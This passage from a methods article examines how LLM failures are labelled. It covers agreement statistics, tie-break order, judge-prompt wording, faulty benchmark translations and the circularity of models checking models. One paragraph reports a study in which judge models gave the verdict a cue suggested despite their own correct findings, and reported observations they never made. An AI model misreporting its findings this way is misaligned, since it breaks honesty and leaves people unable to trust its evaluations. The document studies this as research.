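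*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) kept the original prompt and definitions but replaced the judge with gpt-5-mini. The 0.77 was measured for o1, so it doesn't show how well gpt-5-mini agrees with people.

### Agreement in each category

In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) studied quantised models, which store their weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. They sorted 30,000 answers into six categories, two for correct answers and four for wrong ones. Two people labelled a sample of 300 answers and reached a kappa of 0.906. Two judge models labelled another sample of 600 and agreed on 71.3% of them.

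| Category | Definition | Kappa, two people | Agreement, two models | Cases (models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Failure | Correct, with sound and complete reasoning | 0.852 | 90.3% | 227 |
| Hollow Convergence | Correct, but reasoning is incomplete or can't be verified | 0.723 | 82.2% | 73 |
| Shortcut Collapse | Wrong, skips required steps | 1.000 | 80.6% | 155 |
| Premise Hijacking | Wrong, reasons correctly from a false assumption | 1.000 | 38.8% | 85 |
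| Confidence Snowballing | Wrong, one early error spreads through otherwise correct reasoning | 1.000 | 0.0% | 36 |
| Overcounting | Wrong, passes a correct intermediate answer and keeps going | 1.000 | 7.7% | 13 |

The answer key already separates the first two categories from the other four, so annotators don't have to. The two models chose the same category for about 88% of the correct answers and about 55% of the wrong ones. If the last column counts the first judge's labels, a second judge that labelled every wrong answer Shortcut Collapse would have matched the first on 54% of them. The agreement between the two models was therefore almost useless for explaining wrong answers.

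Zero matches for Confidence Snowballing is also too low to be due to chance. A judge choosing at random among the four categories would have matched about 9 of the 36 cases. The second judge must have followed a different rule or hardly used the label.

An error can fit two categories, and the definitions don't give either one priority, so annotators can use different rules to choose between them. Suppose the model in the jacket problem took the member's discount from the original $80. This fits Premise Hijacking, because the model then reasoned correctly from a false assumption. It also fits Confidence Snowballing, because the model made one early error and did the remaining subtraction correctly.

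This makes the human result surprising. All 21 disagreements between the two people were about whether a correct answer showed enough reasoning. The published kappas imply that roughly 140 of the 300 answers were wrong, and the two people apparently agreed on which of four overlapping categories each of these belonged in. Oladri and colleagues take this as evidence that the taxonomy is sound and the judge is the weak point. It could equally mean that the two people shared conventions missing from the written definitions.

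The published examples wouldn't help a new annotator much. In the example for Shortcut Collapse, a car travels at 60 mph for 2.5 hours, and the model correctly answers 150 miles. In the example for Confidence Snowballing, Sam has 12 marbles and John has three times as many, and the model correctly gives a total of 48. The paper defines both categories as types of wrong answer, so neither example belongs in its category.

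The disagreement affects one of the paper's main findings. When Llama 3.2 3B was stored in a 4-bit format, Shortcut Collapse rose from 44% to 78% of its wrong answers, and Confidence Snowballing fell from 15.8% to almost nothing. Oladri and colleagues regard the rise as the firmer result and the fall as only suggestive. That seems right, because even if the judge's labelling had moved every lost snowballing case to Shortcut Collapse, this would explain only about 16 points of the 34-point rise.

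Rarity also lowers agreement on a category like Overcounting. Suppose 10 of 1,000 failures belong to a category. Each annotator finds nine of them but also wrongly adds 1% of the other 990, and their mistakes are independent. Each annotator then classifies nearly 99% of the failures correctly. But each puts about 19 failures in the category, and only about 8 of these are the same, so either annotator would confirm just 43% of the other's labels. Chance also has a large effect on Overcounting's 7.7% agreement because the category has only 13 cases, and one more match would have doubled the figure.

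### Broad categories and fine ones

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers debates in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Its library of failures has six parent categories, such as failures of consensus and failures of recovery, with 24 narrower labels below them and 11 more at the lowest level.

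Three annotators read each of 200 failed debates. They first described what had gone wrong in their own words, without seeing the library, so its categories couldn't influence what they noticed. The researchers could match 98.1% of the errors the annotators described to a parent category and 93.4% to a fine label. The annotators then saw the library and chose every label that applied.

Pitre and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels that both annotators chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one annotator chooses consensus and recovery, and the other chooses those two plus coordination, the index is 2/3. The average was 0.82 for parent categories and 0.73 for fine labels.

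Agreement is almost certain to be lower on fine labels than on their parent categories, because annotators who choose different fine labels under the same parent still agree on the parent. For example, "answer drift" can count as a consensus failure if the majority keeps changing, or as a recovery failure if the agents abandon a correction they had already made. The label depends on how the drift contributed to the failure, and two careful readers can disagree about that.

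The gap between 0.82 and 0.73 is hard to interpret, however, because the Jaccard index doesn't subtract chance agreement. Recovery failures appear in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4%. Annotators who assigned parent categories at random, at about the right frequencies, would score roughly 0.5. Chance agreement on the fine labels is probably much lower, since most of them are rarer. After a correction for chance, agreement on the fine labels might be about as high as on the parent categories.

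The automatic labels scored 0.91 and 0.84 against the settled human labels, so they may look more reliable than the people. But these scores use F1, which gives higher numbers than the Jaccard index for the same labels. For two sets of labels, a Jaccard index of *J* corresponds to

F1 = 2*J* / (1 + *J*),

which turns the human figures into about 0.90 and 0.84. The automatic labels therefore matched the settled human ones about as well as the annotators matched each other.

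Even the same model may label an error differently on a second run. In a related experiment, Pitre and colleagues had a model check 304 debates for premature consensus in two separate runs, with almost identical definitions. The two runs gave the same label for 81.2% of the debates, a kappa of 0.62.

### Labels for what a model knew or meant

Some MAST modes describe an event that an annotator can find in the trace, such as a repeated step. The mode for being unaware of the conditions for stopping is harder to confirm. An agent that carries on too long may have missed the rule, lost track of it, or decided that the conditions weren't yet met, and the trace can look the same in all three cases. Annotators who agree about every event can therefore still disagree about the label. "Information withholding" has a similar problem, because "withholding" suggests a choice. The researchers who used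 gpt-5-mini as their judge also checked whether agents had passed on particular private facts, which doesn't require judging what the agents intended.

Labelling a debate as "premature consensus" depends on hindsight. Quick agreement looks efficient when the answer is right and hasty when it is wrong. Pitre and colleagues report premature consensus in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. The labels for the failed debates came from a procedure designed to explain failures, whereas the model that labelled the successful ones didn't know how they had ended. In the set of 304 debates, the annotating model never knew the outcome, and each failed debate was paired with a successful one on the same question. Premature consensus was almost equally common in the failed and successful debates in this set. The definition was also somewhat stricter, so the comparison isn't exact, but knowing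 the outcome may account for much of the original difference.

Replacing mental words with visible events helps, but it isn't always enough. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave two models half of a puzzle each and had them solve it by exchanging messages. Four experts then read 100 of these conversations and answered four yes-or-no questions about each. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, and Cohen's kappa between a judge model and the experts' majority vote:

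| Question | Four experts | Judge and majority |
|---|---|---|
| Can every claim be traced to information an agent had? | 0.398 | 0.707 |
| Did an agent ask its partner for a specific fact? | 0.650 | 0.668 |
| Did the agents combine both halves before deciding? | 0.694 | 0.725 |
| Did the receiving agent rework the answer before accepting it? | 0.567 | 0.508 |

The experts agree least on the first question, even though it is about the text and not about what a model noticed or intended. A single invented value anywhere in a long conversation changes the answer, so an expert who misses it or considers it too trivial to count gives the opposite answer. By contrast, one clear request for a fact is enough to answer the second question.

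Experts could also find the same value and still disagree about the category of the error, as a case from the same study shows. Two agents had to plan a route on a street map, and one listed six walls in places where its own map had none. It had swapped the rows and columns, so that a wall at (3, 1), for example, was reported as being at (1, 3). Sun and colleagues classify this as an invented claim. But they designed their puzzles so that agents could describe a position in several valid ways, and someone could reasonably say that the agent reported real walls in the wrong notation.

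The judge agreed with the majority on this question much better than the experts agreed with one another. Sun and colleagues suggest that a majority vote evens out differences in how strict each expert is, which is plausible. The result does not show that the judge is better than an expert. Also, with four voters, some conversations may have had no majority.

### Several labels, or none

Many libraries allow only one category per failure. Of the failed conversations that Sun and colleagues studied, 67% had at least two of the four problems, 20% had exactly one, and 13% had none. Annotators limited to one label would often have had to choose among several real problems, so two of them could have disagreed without either being wrong.

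A failure in *COCOABENCH* (2026), a set of tasks for agents that combine searching, coding and reading images, shows how arbitrary the choice of category can be. An agent had to find the month with the highest profit margin and the year with the most volatile margins. It calculated both but submitted only the month. *COCOABENCH* calls this a format error, but it would also fit the paper's definition of incorrect reasoning, which includes solving a simplified version of the task. In ErrorAtlas it would probably be a Missing Required Element. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled all 712 failures in the study, so the count of format errors depends on how that model separates them from other errors.

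Allowing several labels removes this source of disagreement, but makes the results harder to use. With gpt-5-mini as the judge, 88.2% of conversations had a specification problem, 67.8% a coordination problem and 58.8% a verification problem. These figures don't show a developer which problem to fix first. Annotators who understand the categories in the same way can also disagree because one marks every small fault and another marks only serious ones.

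Another remedy is to let annotators mark a case as unclear, but this only helps if they use the option. The model that looked for premature consensus could answer "present", "absent" or "uncertain". In the labels that Pitre and colleagues used, it never chose "uncertain" in 304 debates, even though its two runs disagreed on almost a fifth of them. If annotators do use the option, a study that leaves out the unclear cases will report higher agreement, but on an easier set of failures.

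Annotators can instead discuss the unclear cases. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (2025), three experts divided up records of failed multi-agent runs and marked each label they assigned as certain or uncertain. They settled the uncertain ones together, then checked one another's work and discussed any remaining problems until they agreed. This probably produces better labels than one person would alone, but it takes much of the experts' time, and agreement reached this way doesn't show that they would have agreed independently.

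Boundary examples show annotators what to do with cases that nearly fit. Sun and colleagues gave their experts a guide with several worked examples for each question, and warned them, for instance, that a wrong final answer doesn't prove that an agent invented something. The experts' agreement on that question was still only 0.398. A guide can settle the kinds of case its writers thought of, but a tired annotator can still miss one false value in a long conversation. A team that adds examples halfway through also has to relabel the earlier failures, as with any change to a definition.

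### Annotators from different developers

Two runs of one model, or two models from the same company, can make the same mistakes. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages*, therefore chose judges from two Chinese developers, glm-5.1 from Zhipu and kimi-k2.6 from Moonshot. The judges assessed failures on CangjieBench, a set of 248 tasks in Cangjie, a programming language released in 2024.

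One of the researchers read 788 failed programs by GPT-5 and grouped them into six categories, such as foreign syntax, calls to functions that don't exist, and logic errors. A seventh covers programs that ran out of time. Each judge then received the error message, the first failing line and a short example of every category, and had to choose one label and quote evidence for it. Across nearly 11,000 failures, agreement between the judges (kappa) was 0.989 when the models had written programs from a description and 0.981 when they had translated them from Python.

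These are the highest figures of any study here, even though the judges had to choose a single label. Requiring one label evidently reduces agreement very little when a clear rule determines the choice. Cheng and colleagues categorised the first failure that the software reported, so the judges didn't have to decide which of several errors mattered most. They could also take most of the label from the error message.

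For the same reason, the result is weak evidence on whether judge models from two developers are better than judge models from one. Two models from the same company would probably also have agreed on what a compiler message meant. Using different developers matters more when judges have to interpret a text. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, three additional judge models received the same final responses, reference answers and failure definitions, and still disagreed about the detailed type of failure. Some of the runs had failed because they never finished properly. A judge may be unable to tell this from the final response, and adding a judge from another company wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

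Using two developers roughly doubles the labelling work, and it can't detect mistakes that the categories force both of them to make. Cheng and colleagues define foreign syntax as invalid code that mirrors another language, such as a condition written as in Python, but they have no category for other invalid syntax. If the developers see a simple slip in Cangjie's own grammar, foreign syntax is the best category available to both of them. Their near-perfect agreement is good evidence that most of these programs failed on syntax, but much weaker evidence that the syntax came from another language.

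## Why can the same failures give different category shares?

Most studies that sort errors report percentages, such as the share of a model's failures that come from misreading. These shares depend on the mix of benchmarks, but they can also change when the failures stay the same. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) tried to measure one kind of reasoning failure in twelve models and found that much of the result came from how it was measured. The share depended on the order in which a program tested the categories, the wording of the judge model's instructions, and mistakes in the questions.

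### A weakness that appeared in every model

The category, which Beesetty called Compositional Collapse, covers answers in which a model identifies a required part of a problem and then drops or misapplies it. In the jacket problem, a model might write that the member's discount comes off the sale price and correctly calculate a sale price of $64, but still subtract $8.

The test problems came from a multilingual benchmark based on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The 22 problems had only eight distinct structures, and problems with the same structure differed only in their numbers. Each problem appeared in nine languages, and the whole set covered eleven. Beesetty removed 60 records spoiled by software errors, which left 2,316 graded answers, of which 1,546 were wrong.

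One judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read every answer alongside the question and the reference answer. It looked separately for evidence of three categories and either quoted the relevant text or wrote "none":

- Compositional Collapse, as described above
- Reasoning Drift, in which the early steps are right but a later step introduces an error that spreads
- Format Instability, in which the answer breaks a required output structure (this applied to only one group of problems)

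A short program then gave each failure a single label. It checked for Collapse first and stopped at the first category with any evidence. Failures without evidence for any of the three went into a fourth category, Mismodeling. Collapse was the most common category in all twelve models.

### The order in which a program tests the categories

The judge found evidence for more than one category in 775 of the 1,546 failures, or 50.1%. In 761 of these, the two categories were Collapse and Drift. The definitions make this overlap likely, because an answer that notices a requirement and then drops it has usually taken a correct early step and made a later error. The jacket answer above fits both categories.

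If a failure can have only one label, something has to decide between the categories that fit. This is the *tie-break order*, the order in which a program or annotator tests the categories. Ten invented failures show its effect:

| Evidence found | Failures | Label if Collapse is tested first | Label if Drift is tested first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse and Drift | 5 | Collapse | Drift |
| Collapse only | 3 | Collapse | Collapse |
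| Drift only | 1 | Drift | Drift |
| Neither | 1 | Mismodeling | Mismodeling |

When Collapse comes first, it accounts for eight of the ten failures and Drift accounts for one. When Drift comes first, Collapse accounts for three and Drift for six, even though the judge's evidence is the same.

Three of Beesetty's categories have their own evidence, and they can be tested in six orders. Across these orders, Collapse's share ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% and Drift's from 14.9% to 64.7%. Collapse was the largest category in three orders and Drift in the other three. Mismodeling stayed at 8.5% because failures with no evidence for any of the three categories end up there in any order.

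Beesetty's figures for individual models suggest that comparing models by their category shares isn't safe either, even though the same order applies to all of them. The last column below subtracts the number of failures with several categories from the number with Collapse evidence. This works because nearly all the overlaps are between Collapse and Drift, but the results are approximate except for Claude Sonnet 5.

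| Model | Wrong answers | Evidence for several categories | Collapse share, Collapse first | Collapse share, Drift first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64 | 10.9% | 62.5% | 51.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59 | 30.5% | 66.1% | about 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62 | 38.7% | 50.0% | about 11% |
| Yi-34b | 175 | 58.3% | 89.1% | about 31% |
| Neural-Chat-7b | 184 | 72.3% | 90.2% | about 18% |

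When Collapse comes first in the order, Neural-Chat-7b has the highest Collapse share of the twelve models and Claude Sonnet 5 has the second lowest. When Drift comes first, Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest Drift share and Neural-Chat-7b has the second lowest. The order affects some models more than others because some have more failures that fit more than one category.

Giving each failure a single label makes the shares add up to 100%, but a comparison between two models can still depend on the tie-break used when a failure fits more than one category. This weakens a common argument for single labels. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), for example, has a judge assign exactly one failure mode per attempt so that counts are comparable across tasks and models.

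The overlap comes partly from weak models. Four of the twelve models got fewer than 10% of the problems right, and 62.6% of their failures had evidence for several categories, compared with 38.7% for the other eight. Claude Sonnet 5's unusually low figure is hard to interpret because the model was judging its own answers. Its errors may be easier to tell apart, or it may have been more decisive about its own work.

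Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse was the dominant failure and instead reported that 76.4% of all failures show some evidence of it. This is the same share Collapse gets when the program tests for it first. On the same basis, 64.7% of failures show some evidence of Drift. Together the two figures exceed 100%, so readers can see that the categories overlap.

Few studies publish enough detail to show whether they have the same problem. In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) sorted wrong answers to Chinese university exam questions by hand, giving each error one label according to a fixed order of priority. The two categories at the top of the order, gaps in subject knowledge (47.7%) and misunderstanding (39.8%), were also the largest. They may well be the models' main weaknesses, but we can't tell from the shares alone whether the order affected them.

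Another option is to let the judge set the priority for each failure. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), two judge models listed the causes of each error in order, and the first became its primary label. This is more flexible than a fixed order, but researchers can't test the order's effect just by reversing it and rerunning a program. Domain experts reviewed all 19,595 labels and checked whether the primary category matched the error in the answer. This review should catch plainly wrong labels, but if two categories fit equally well, either would pass.

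### The same problem without a judge model

Ties also arise when no model interprets the answers. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three small quantised models on tasks with Polish instructions and English-language weather tools. A scoring program attached error tags to each failed run, and a second program turned the tags into one label by applying these rules in order:

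1. If the final answer was wrong, the failure was an arithmetic error (or a rounding artifact, if the answer was very close to the right one).
2. Otherwise, if the model's output was malformed, it was a protocol error.
3. Otherwise, if the final answer was missing or the tool calls were unexpected or out of order, it was "tool fixation".

One of the models, PLLuM, had 140 failures on the tasks that required arithmetic, and the program labelled 130 of them arithmetic errors. But only 39 of the 140 had tags from a single category, and reversing the order of the rules would relabel the other 101, or 72%. In 90 failures, a wrong answer appeared together with fixation tags. The program always gives the same label to the same failure, but most of PLLuM's labels depend on the order of the rules, which Prejzner chose in advance. Prejzner recognised this and described PLLuM's failures by counting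 all their tags instead.

For another model, Bielik-Minitron-7B, there was a good reason to put the protocol category first. At 8-bit precision, 18 of its 21 failures had both protocol and fixation tags. The model often wrote the name of a tool in a field that should have contained the instruction to call a tool. The software rejected the step, so the tool never ran, and the scoring program recorded the missing call as a second error. When Prejzner added a step to correct malformed calls, five of six failures in one group of tasks became passes, although the six came from only three different prompts, each used twice. In this case the protocol error led to the fixation tag, so "protocol error" is the more useful label.

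### The wording of the judge's instructions

Beesetty also checked the judge's labels against human labels. Eleven native speakers, one for each language, read 179 of the answers. They judged 142 answers wrong and, for each of these, said whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They did not see the judge's labels or the name of the category.

The humans and the judge agreed almost perfectly on whether the final answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932. Their labels for Collapse were very different:

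| | Human: yes | Human: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: no | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.507. The judge said "yes" to 66.2% of the answers and the humans to 36.6%. Chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.662 × 0.366 + 0.338 × 0.634, or about 0.457. Kappa is therefore

κ = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) ≈ 0.093.

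A kappa this low could mean the category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or that the judge was applying it in an unusual way. To find out which, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers. The new reviewers marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the kappa between the two rounds of human labels was 0.659, while the kappa between the judge and either round was no higher than 0.094. So people could apply the category fairly consistently, and the problem lay with the judge or its instructions.

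Beesetty then gave the same judge model the instructions that the humans had received, word for word:

| Labels compared | Answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First humans and second humans | 121 | 0.659 |
| Judge with original instructions and second humans | 106 | 0.147 |
| Judge with humans' instructions and second humans | 106 | 0.636 |
| Judge with humans' instructions and first humans | 106 | 0.537 |
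| Judge with original and with humans' instructions | 106 | 0.197 |

With the new instructions, the judge agreed with the second human annotators almost as closely as the first human annotators had. It also found Collapse in 44.3% of the answers, about as often as people did. Its new labels had little in common with its old ones, even though the same model had labelled the same answers.

The two sets of instructions differed in at least four ways. The original definition covered details that the model had "noticed or invented", while the humans' definition covered only details it had noticed. The original instructions asked the judge to look for evidence of every category in every answer, which may have encouraged it to find some, while the humans answered one yes-or-no question about answers already judged wrong. The humans also saw an example of Collapse, and the judge did not. Finally,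 the original instructions told the judge to grade against the reference answer. Beesetty changed all of these at once and also let the judge answer "unclear", so the experiment can't show which change mattered most.

The main reason for caution is that both rounds of humans and the judge in the rerun saw the same example, a clean case in which a model works out a quantity and then leaves it out of the final step. They may have agreed because they were all looking for answers that resembled it, and a different example might have produced a different rate. The comparison also slightly favours the judge, because it leaves out 15 answers that the judge had marked as unclear. If hard cases were more common among these, including them would have lowered its kappa.

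DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used as a second judge with the original instructions, had a kappa of 0.348 with Claude Sonnet 5 but no more than 0.090 with either group of humans. A study that used only these two models would have found modest agreement and missed how little either model agreed with human readers.

Wider evidence suggests that models can label much as people do when given the same instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave models the detailed guides that human annotators of political texts had used. In one dataset, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original annotators at about 0.44 on a chance-corrected scale, close to the annotators' own modest agreement with each other of 0.45.

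Much smaller changes in wording can also matter. In Liu's *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), GPT-4o mini sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, and its accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% across 20 prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of a prompt shifted a model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only about 3 points, which could have been chance.

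Changing the definition of one category can also alter the count of another. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve categories. The model put many reports that belonged in "Other" into "Assassination", whose guidance mentioned bodies found with bullet wounds but did not require evidence that someone had targeted the victim. Tai and Li added that requirement and clarified when to use "Other". On new reports, the F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The score for "Riot" also rose, from 0.73 to 0.77, although they had not changed its definition.

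Wording that helps one model may hurt another. In a second dataset, about politicians claiming credit for European Union decisions, Tai and Li rewrote a category definition to suit the model Gemma. Gemma's F1 score for that category rose by 0.044, but Llama's fell by 0.029. A team that replaces its judge should therefore test the instructions again, even if they haven't changed.

### Faulty questions that look like weak models

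The judge found Collapse in 94 of the 142 answers, 1.81 times as many as the 52 in which the first human labellers found it. Beesetty split these figures by language and then by problem, and found that much of the excess came from two problems.

One version of the problem asks what percentage of a total of 900 animals have spots. In the English text, each dog belonging to a man called Ibrahim has "13 puppies with spots", which makes 702 spotted puppies. Another 99 animals also have spots, so the reference answer is

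(99 + 702) / 900 = 801/900 = 89%.

The Bengali and Chinese translations include the 13 puppies per dog but omit their spots. A reader therefore has no reason to count the 702 puppies as spotted, and the answer becomes 99/900, or 11%, which is the answer in the Bengali transcripts. All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages because the scoring still required 89%.

The human sample included 32 answers to the two faulty translations. The judge labelled 27 of them Collapse, while the first human reviewers gave that label to 4 and the second reviewers to 8. The judge and the reviewers had all seen the translated question and the reference answer. But the judge had been told to grade against the reference, so a model that counted the puppies but not their spots appeared to have dropped part of the problem. One of the second reviewers noted that the translated question never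 mentioned spots.

Beesetty reports that the judge's excess falls from 1.81 to 1.17 without this group of problems. That figure also leaves out 25 answers in languages whose translations were intact. The published counts allow the two steps to be separated:

| Answers included | Number | Judge: Collapse | First humans: Collapse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 142 | 94 | 52 | 1.81 |
| Without the faulty translations | 110 | 67 | 48 | 1.40 |
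| Without these two problems in any language | 85 | 48 | 41 | 1.17 |

The faulty translations therefore account for about half of the excess. In the 25 answers to intact versions, the judge still found Collapse 19 times, while the humans found it 7 times. Most of these answers were in Telugu, where Beesetty was the first reviewer, so one person's strictness might explain part of the gap.

Removing the whole group doesn't bring the judge and the humans into agreement either. On the remaining 85 answers, they find Collapse at similar rates, 56.5% and 48.2%, but often in different answers, so kappa is only 0.180.

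Mistakes of this kind are hard to find automatically. Beesetty compared the numbers in each translation and caught several other faults. In one, the English says that eight apartments are vacant in each of five complexes, but the Chinese says that every apartment is vacant, which changes the answer from 40 to 500. This check missed the mistake about the spotted puppies because the number 13 was still in the translation.

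Benchmark errors do more damage when templates repeat them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in benchmarks such as GSM8K reappear in newer benchmarks built from them, sometimes in many generated variants. One bad translation can then produce a series of very similar failures, which anyone grouping failures by similarity could easily mistake for a consistent weakness of the model.

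Faulty questions and scoring rules can account for most of a model's apparent failures. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in several languages. GPT-5 initially got 50 of the French problems wrong. Scoring French number formats correctly, in which 2.000 means two thousand, raised its score by 10 percentage points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. That left four wrong answers, and the gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2. A weakness library built from the original 50 failures would mostly have described faults in the benchmark.

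The corrected scores may be a little too high. Peter and colleagues looked for faulty questions among those that most strong models failed and rewrote questions until the models could solve them, so their procedure was more likely to remove failures than to add them. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) estimated a smaller effect across several benchmarks, with translation errors lowering accuracy by about 6 to 8 points. They also found that these errors mainly shift scores and leave the ranking of models much the same, which is reassuring for leaderboards but doesn't help someone counting causes of failure.

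Prejzner found similar problems in the scoring of the Polish tasks. On one set of ten tasks, an 11-billion-parameter model appeared to succeed only twice. In seven more cases it had made the right calls and calculated the right number, but the scoring program rejected the answer because it was a number rather than a text string. On another set, the program failed any run that used a tool, although nobody had told the model that tools were forbidden. Four of the model's ten runs on that set gave exactly the right answer and failed only because they used a tool.

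When Prejzner repeated those ten tasks with the rule in the prompt, the model stopped using tools but still got only one right. In eight of the ten runs, it averaged all four temperature readings when the question asked for just two. The score had hardly changed, but a model error now caused most of the failures.

A library can give faulty questions their own category. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of models on Korean benchmarks, has one for wrong reference answers, ambiguous or duplicate options, and typing errors, separate from failures of knowledge and of application. This category contains 342 of the 5,808 wrong responses, or about 6%. Annotators still have to notice that a question is faulty before they can assign a response to it.

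### Four checks before comparing failure rates

Beesetty recommends four checks for anyone who wants to compare how often different models fail in a particular way:

1. Change the order in which the categories are tested. If the largest category changes, report a figure that doesn't depend on the order.
2. Report how many failures have evidence for more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample, and make sure it covers the hard cases.
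4. If the judge and the people differ consistently in one direction, read the failures behind the difference before reporting it as a rate.

The first two take almost no work if the judge recorded its evidence for each category separately. Researchers who kept only the final labels would have to run the judge again.

The human sample costs more, and a partial one can mislead. When Beesetty had results from only six languages, the judge and the humans reported Collapse at nearly the same rate (62.1% and 58.6%), but the first reviews happened to be in the languages where the models performed best. I'd add a second human round to the list wherever a team can afford it, because without one Beesetty would have blamed the category instead of the prompt.

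The study was small and examined only one category, which Beesetty had invented, in school mathematics problems with eight structures. Each language had one reviewer per round, so a difference between languages could be a difference between reviewers. No third reviewer settled the 20 cases whose labels differed between rounds. Other categories may overlap less than Collapse and Drift do, and other prompts may match human readers better from the start. The human sample had too few answers per model to show whether better instructions would change which models appear most prone to Collapse.

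## What goes wrong when a model explains, sorts and checks the errors?

Beesetty discovered how oddly the judge was applying the Compositional Collapse label only because people had labelled some of the same answers. Many teams use models for every step. One model explains each failure, merges the explanations into categories and assigns the failures to them, and a second model checks the result. An assumption made in the first step can pass through all the others unnoticed.

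Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge in ErrorMap that using language models to analyse language models' mistakes is "somewhat circular". They defend the approach by arguing that checking an explanation is generally easier than writing one, but add that this may not always hold.

### Four kinds of circularity

The simplest kind is a label that restates the failure. If a model gets a logic puzzle wrong and the judge calls this a "reasoning error", the label adds nothing to the score. More technical definitions can have the same defect. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. Its cause "capability limitation" covers agents that choose a reasonable strategy but fail to carry it out correctly. Calling the strategy reasonable is informative, because it could have been a bad one, but the rest of the definition only repeats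 that the run failed. "Took the second discount from the original price" is a better label for the jacket answer, because it would be false if the model's working showed a discount of $6.40.

Telling a judge that an answer is wrong pushes it to find a fault. ErrorMap tells its judge that each answer was "labeled incorrect" and instructs it to identify the first major error. If the jacket benchmark had listed $56 as its reference answer, the judge would have had to explain what was wrong with $57.60. "Took the member's discount from the sale price instead of the list price" would have sounded reasonable. Beesetty's judge did much the same with the faulty translations. ErrorMap's judge can leave its fields blank, but the prompt still encourages it to look for an error.

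*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) compares a judge's behaviour with and without a cue that points to a particular verdict. When the cue changed the verdict, the judge had usually investigated the run and stated the correct conclusion, but then gave the verdict the cue suggested. In other cases it reported an observation it never made, added a requirement the task did not contain, or stopped investigating as soon as it found a sign that supported the cue.

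Examples in a prompt can also become categories that researchers later report as discoveries. ErrorMap's prompt for building categories uses "Factual Error" as its example of a good name, and that category appears both in ErrorAtlas and among the five categories for MMLU-Pro. The prompt for writing case labels contains the sample title "Causal Misinterpretation", and a category with the same name appeared when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had a different model build the library. Factual Error might have appeared without the example, since models do make factual errors, and the second model's library had no counterpart to it even with the example. Rerunning the procedure with different examples would show how much they matter.

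Finally, a checker may share the assumptions of the model that built the library. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes how this can happen with medical images. If a public dataset systematically omits some abnormalities, a model trained on it will miss them too. A test against the same dataset will then score the model's misses as correct and penalize people who distrust the model and spot the abnormalities.

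Using a model from another company as the checker doesn't fully solve this. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B mark themes in 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about the pandemic. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.47 against the majority label of five people, and Llama had 0.44. Llama had 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. The comparison is slightly uneven, because a majority vote drops any theme that only one or two people chose. Still, GPT-4's labels would have looked more accurate to a team that checked them with Llama than to one that checked them with people.

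### What ErrorMap's checks measured

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built the library with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but ran most of their checks with a model from a different developer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

In a test of the sorting, the checker saw a failure with two category names, the one assigned to that failure and one drawn at random from the library. It chose the assigned category about 92% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, so the assignments are far from random.

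But a randomly chosen alternative category is usually easy to reject. The equation answer, which boxed only one of three solutions, went into Missing Required Element. The random alternative could have been Unit Conversion Error or Inappropriate Refusal, which nobody who had read the answer would choose. Only three of the other 16 categories are plausible alternatives: Counting/Enumeration Error, Incomplete Reasoning and Output Formatting Error.

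Suppose that a checker always rejects an absurd alternative but can only guess when the alternative is plausible. If *k* of the 16 other categories are plausible, then

expected accuracy = 1 − ½ × *k*/16.

If each failure has three plausible rival categories, a checker that guesses whenever it is shown one of them would score 91%. The published 92% would need an average of about 2.6 plausible rivals, so a checker that could not tell neighbouring categories apart at all could have produced it. The MMLU-Pro result is somewhat stronger evidence that the checker can tell categories apart. That library has only five categories, so a random rival is more often a close one, and the checker still preferred the assigned category 91% of the time. Guessing would explain this only if failures had about 0.7 plausible rivals on average.

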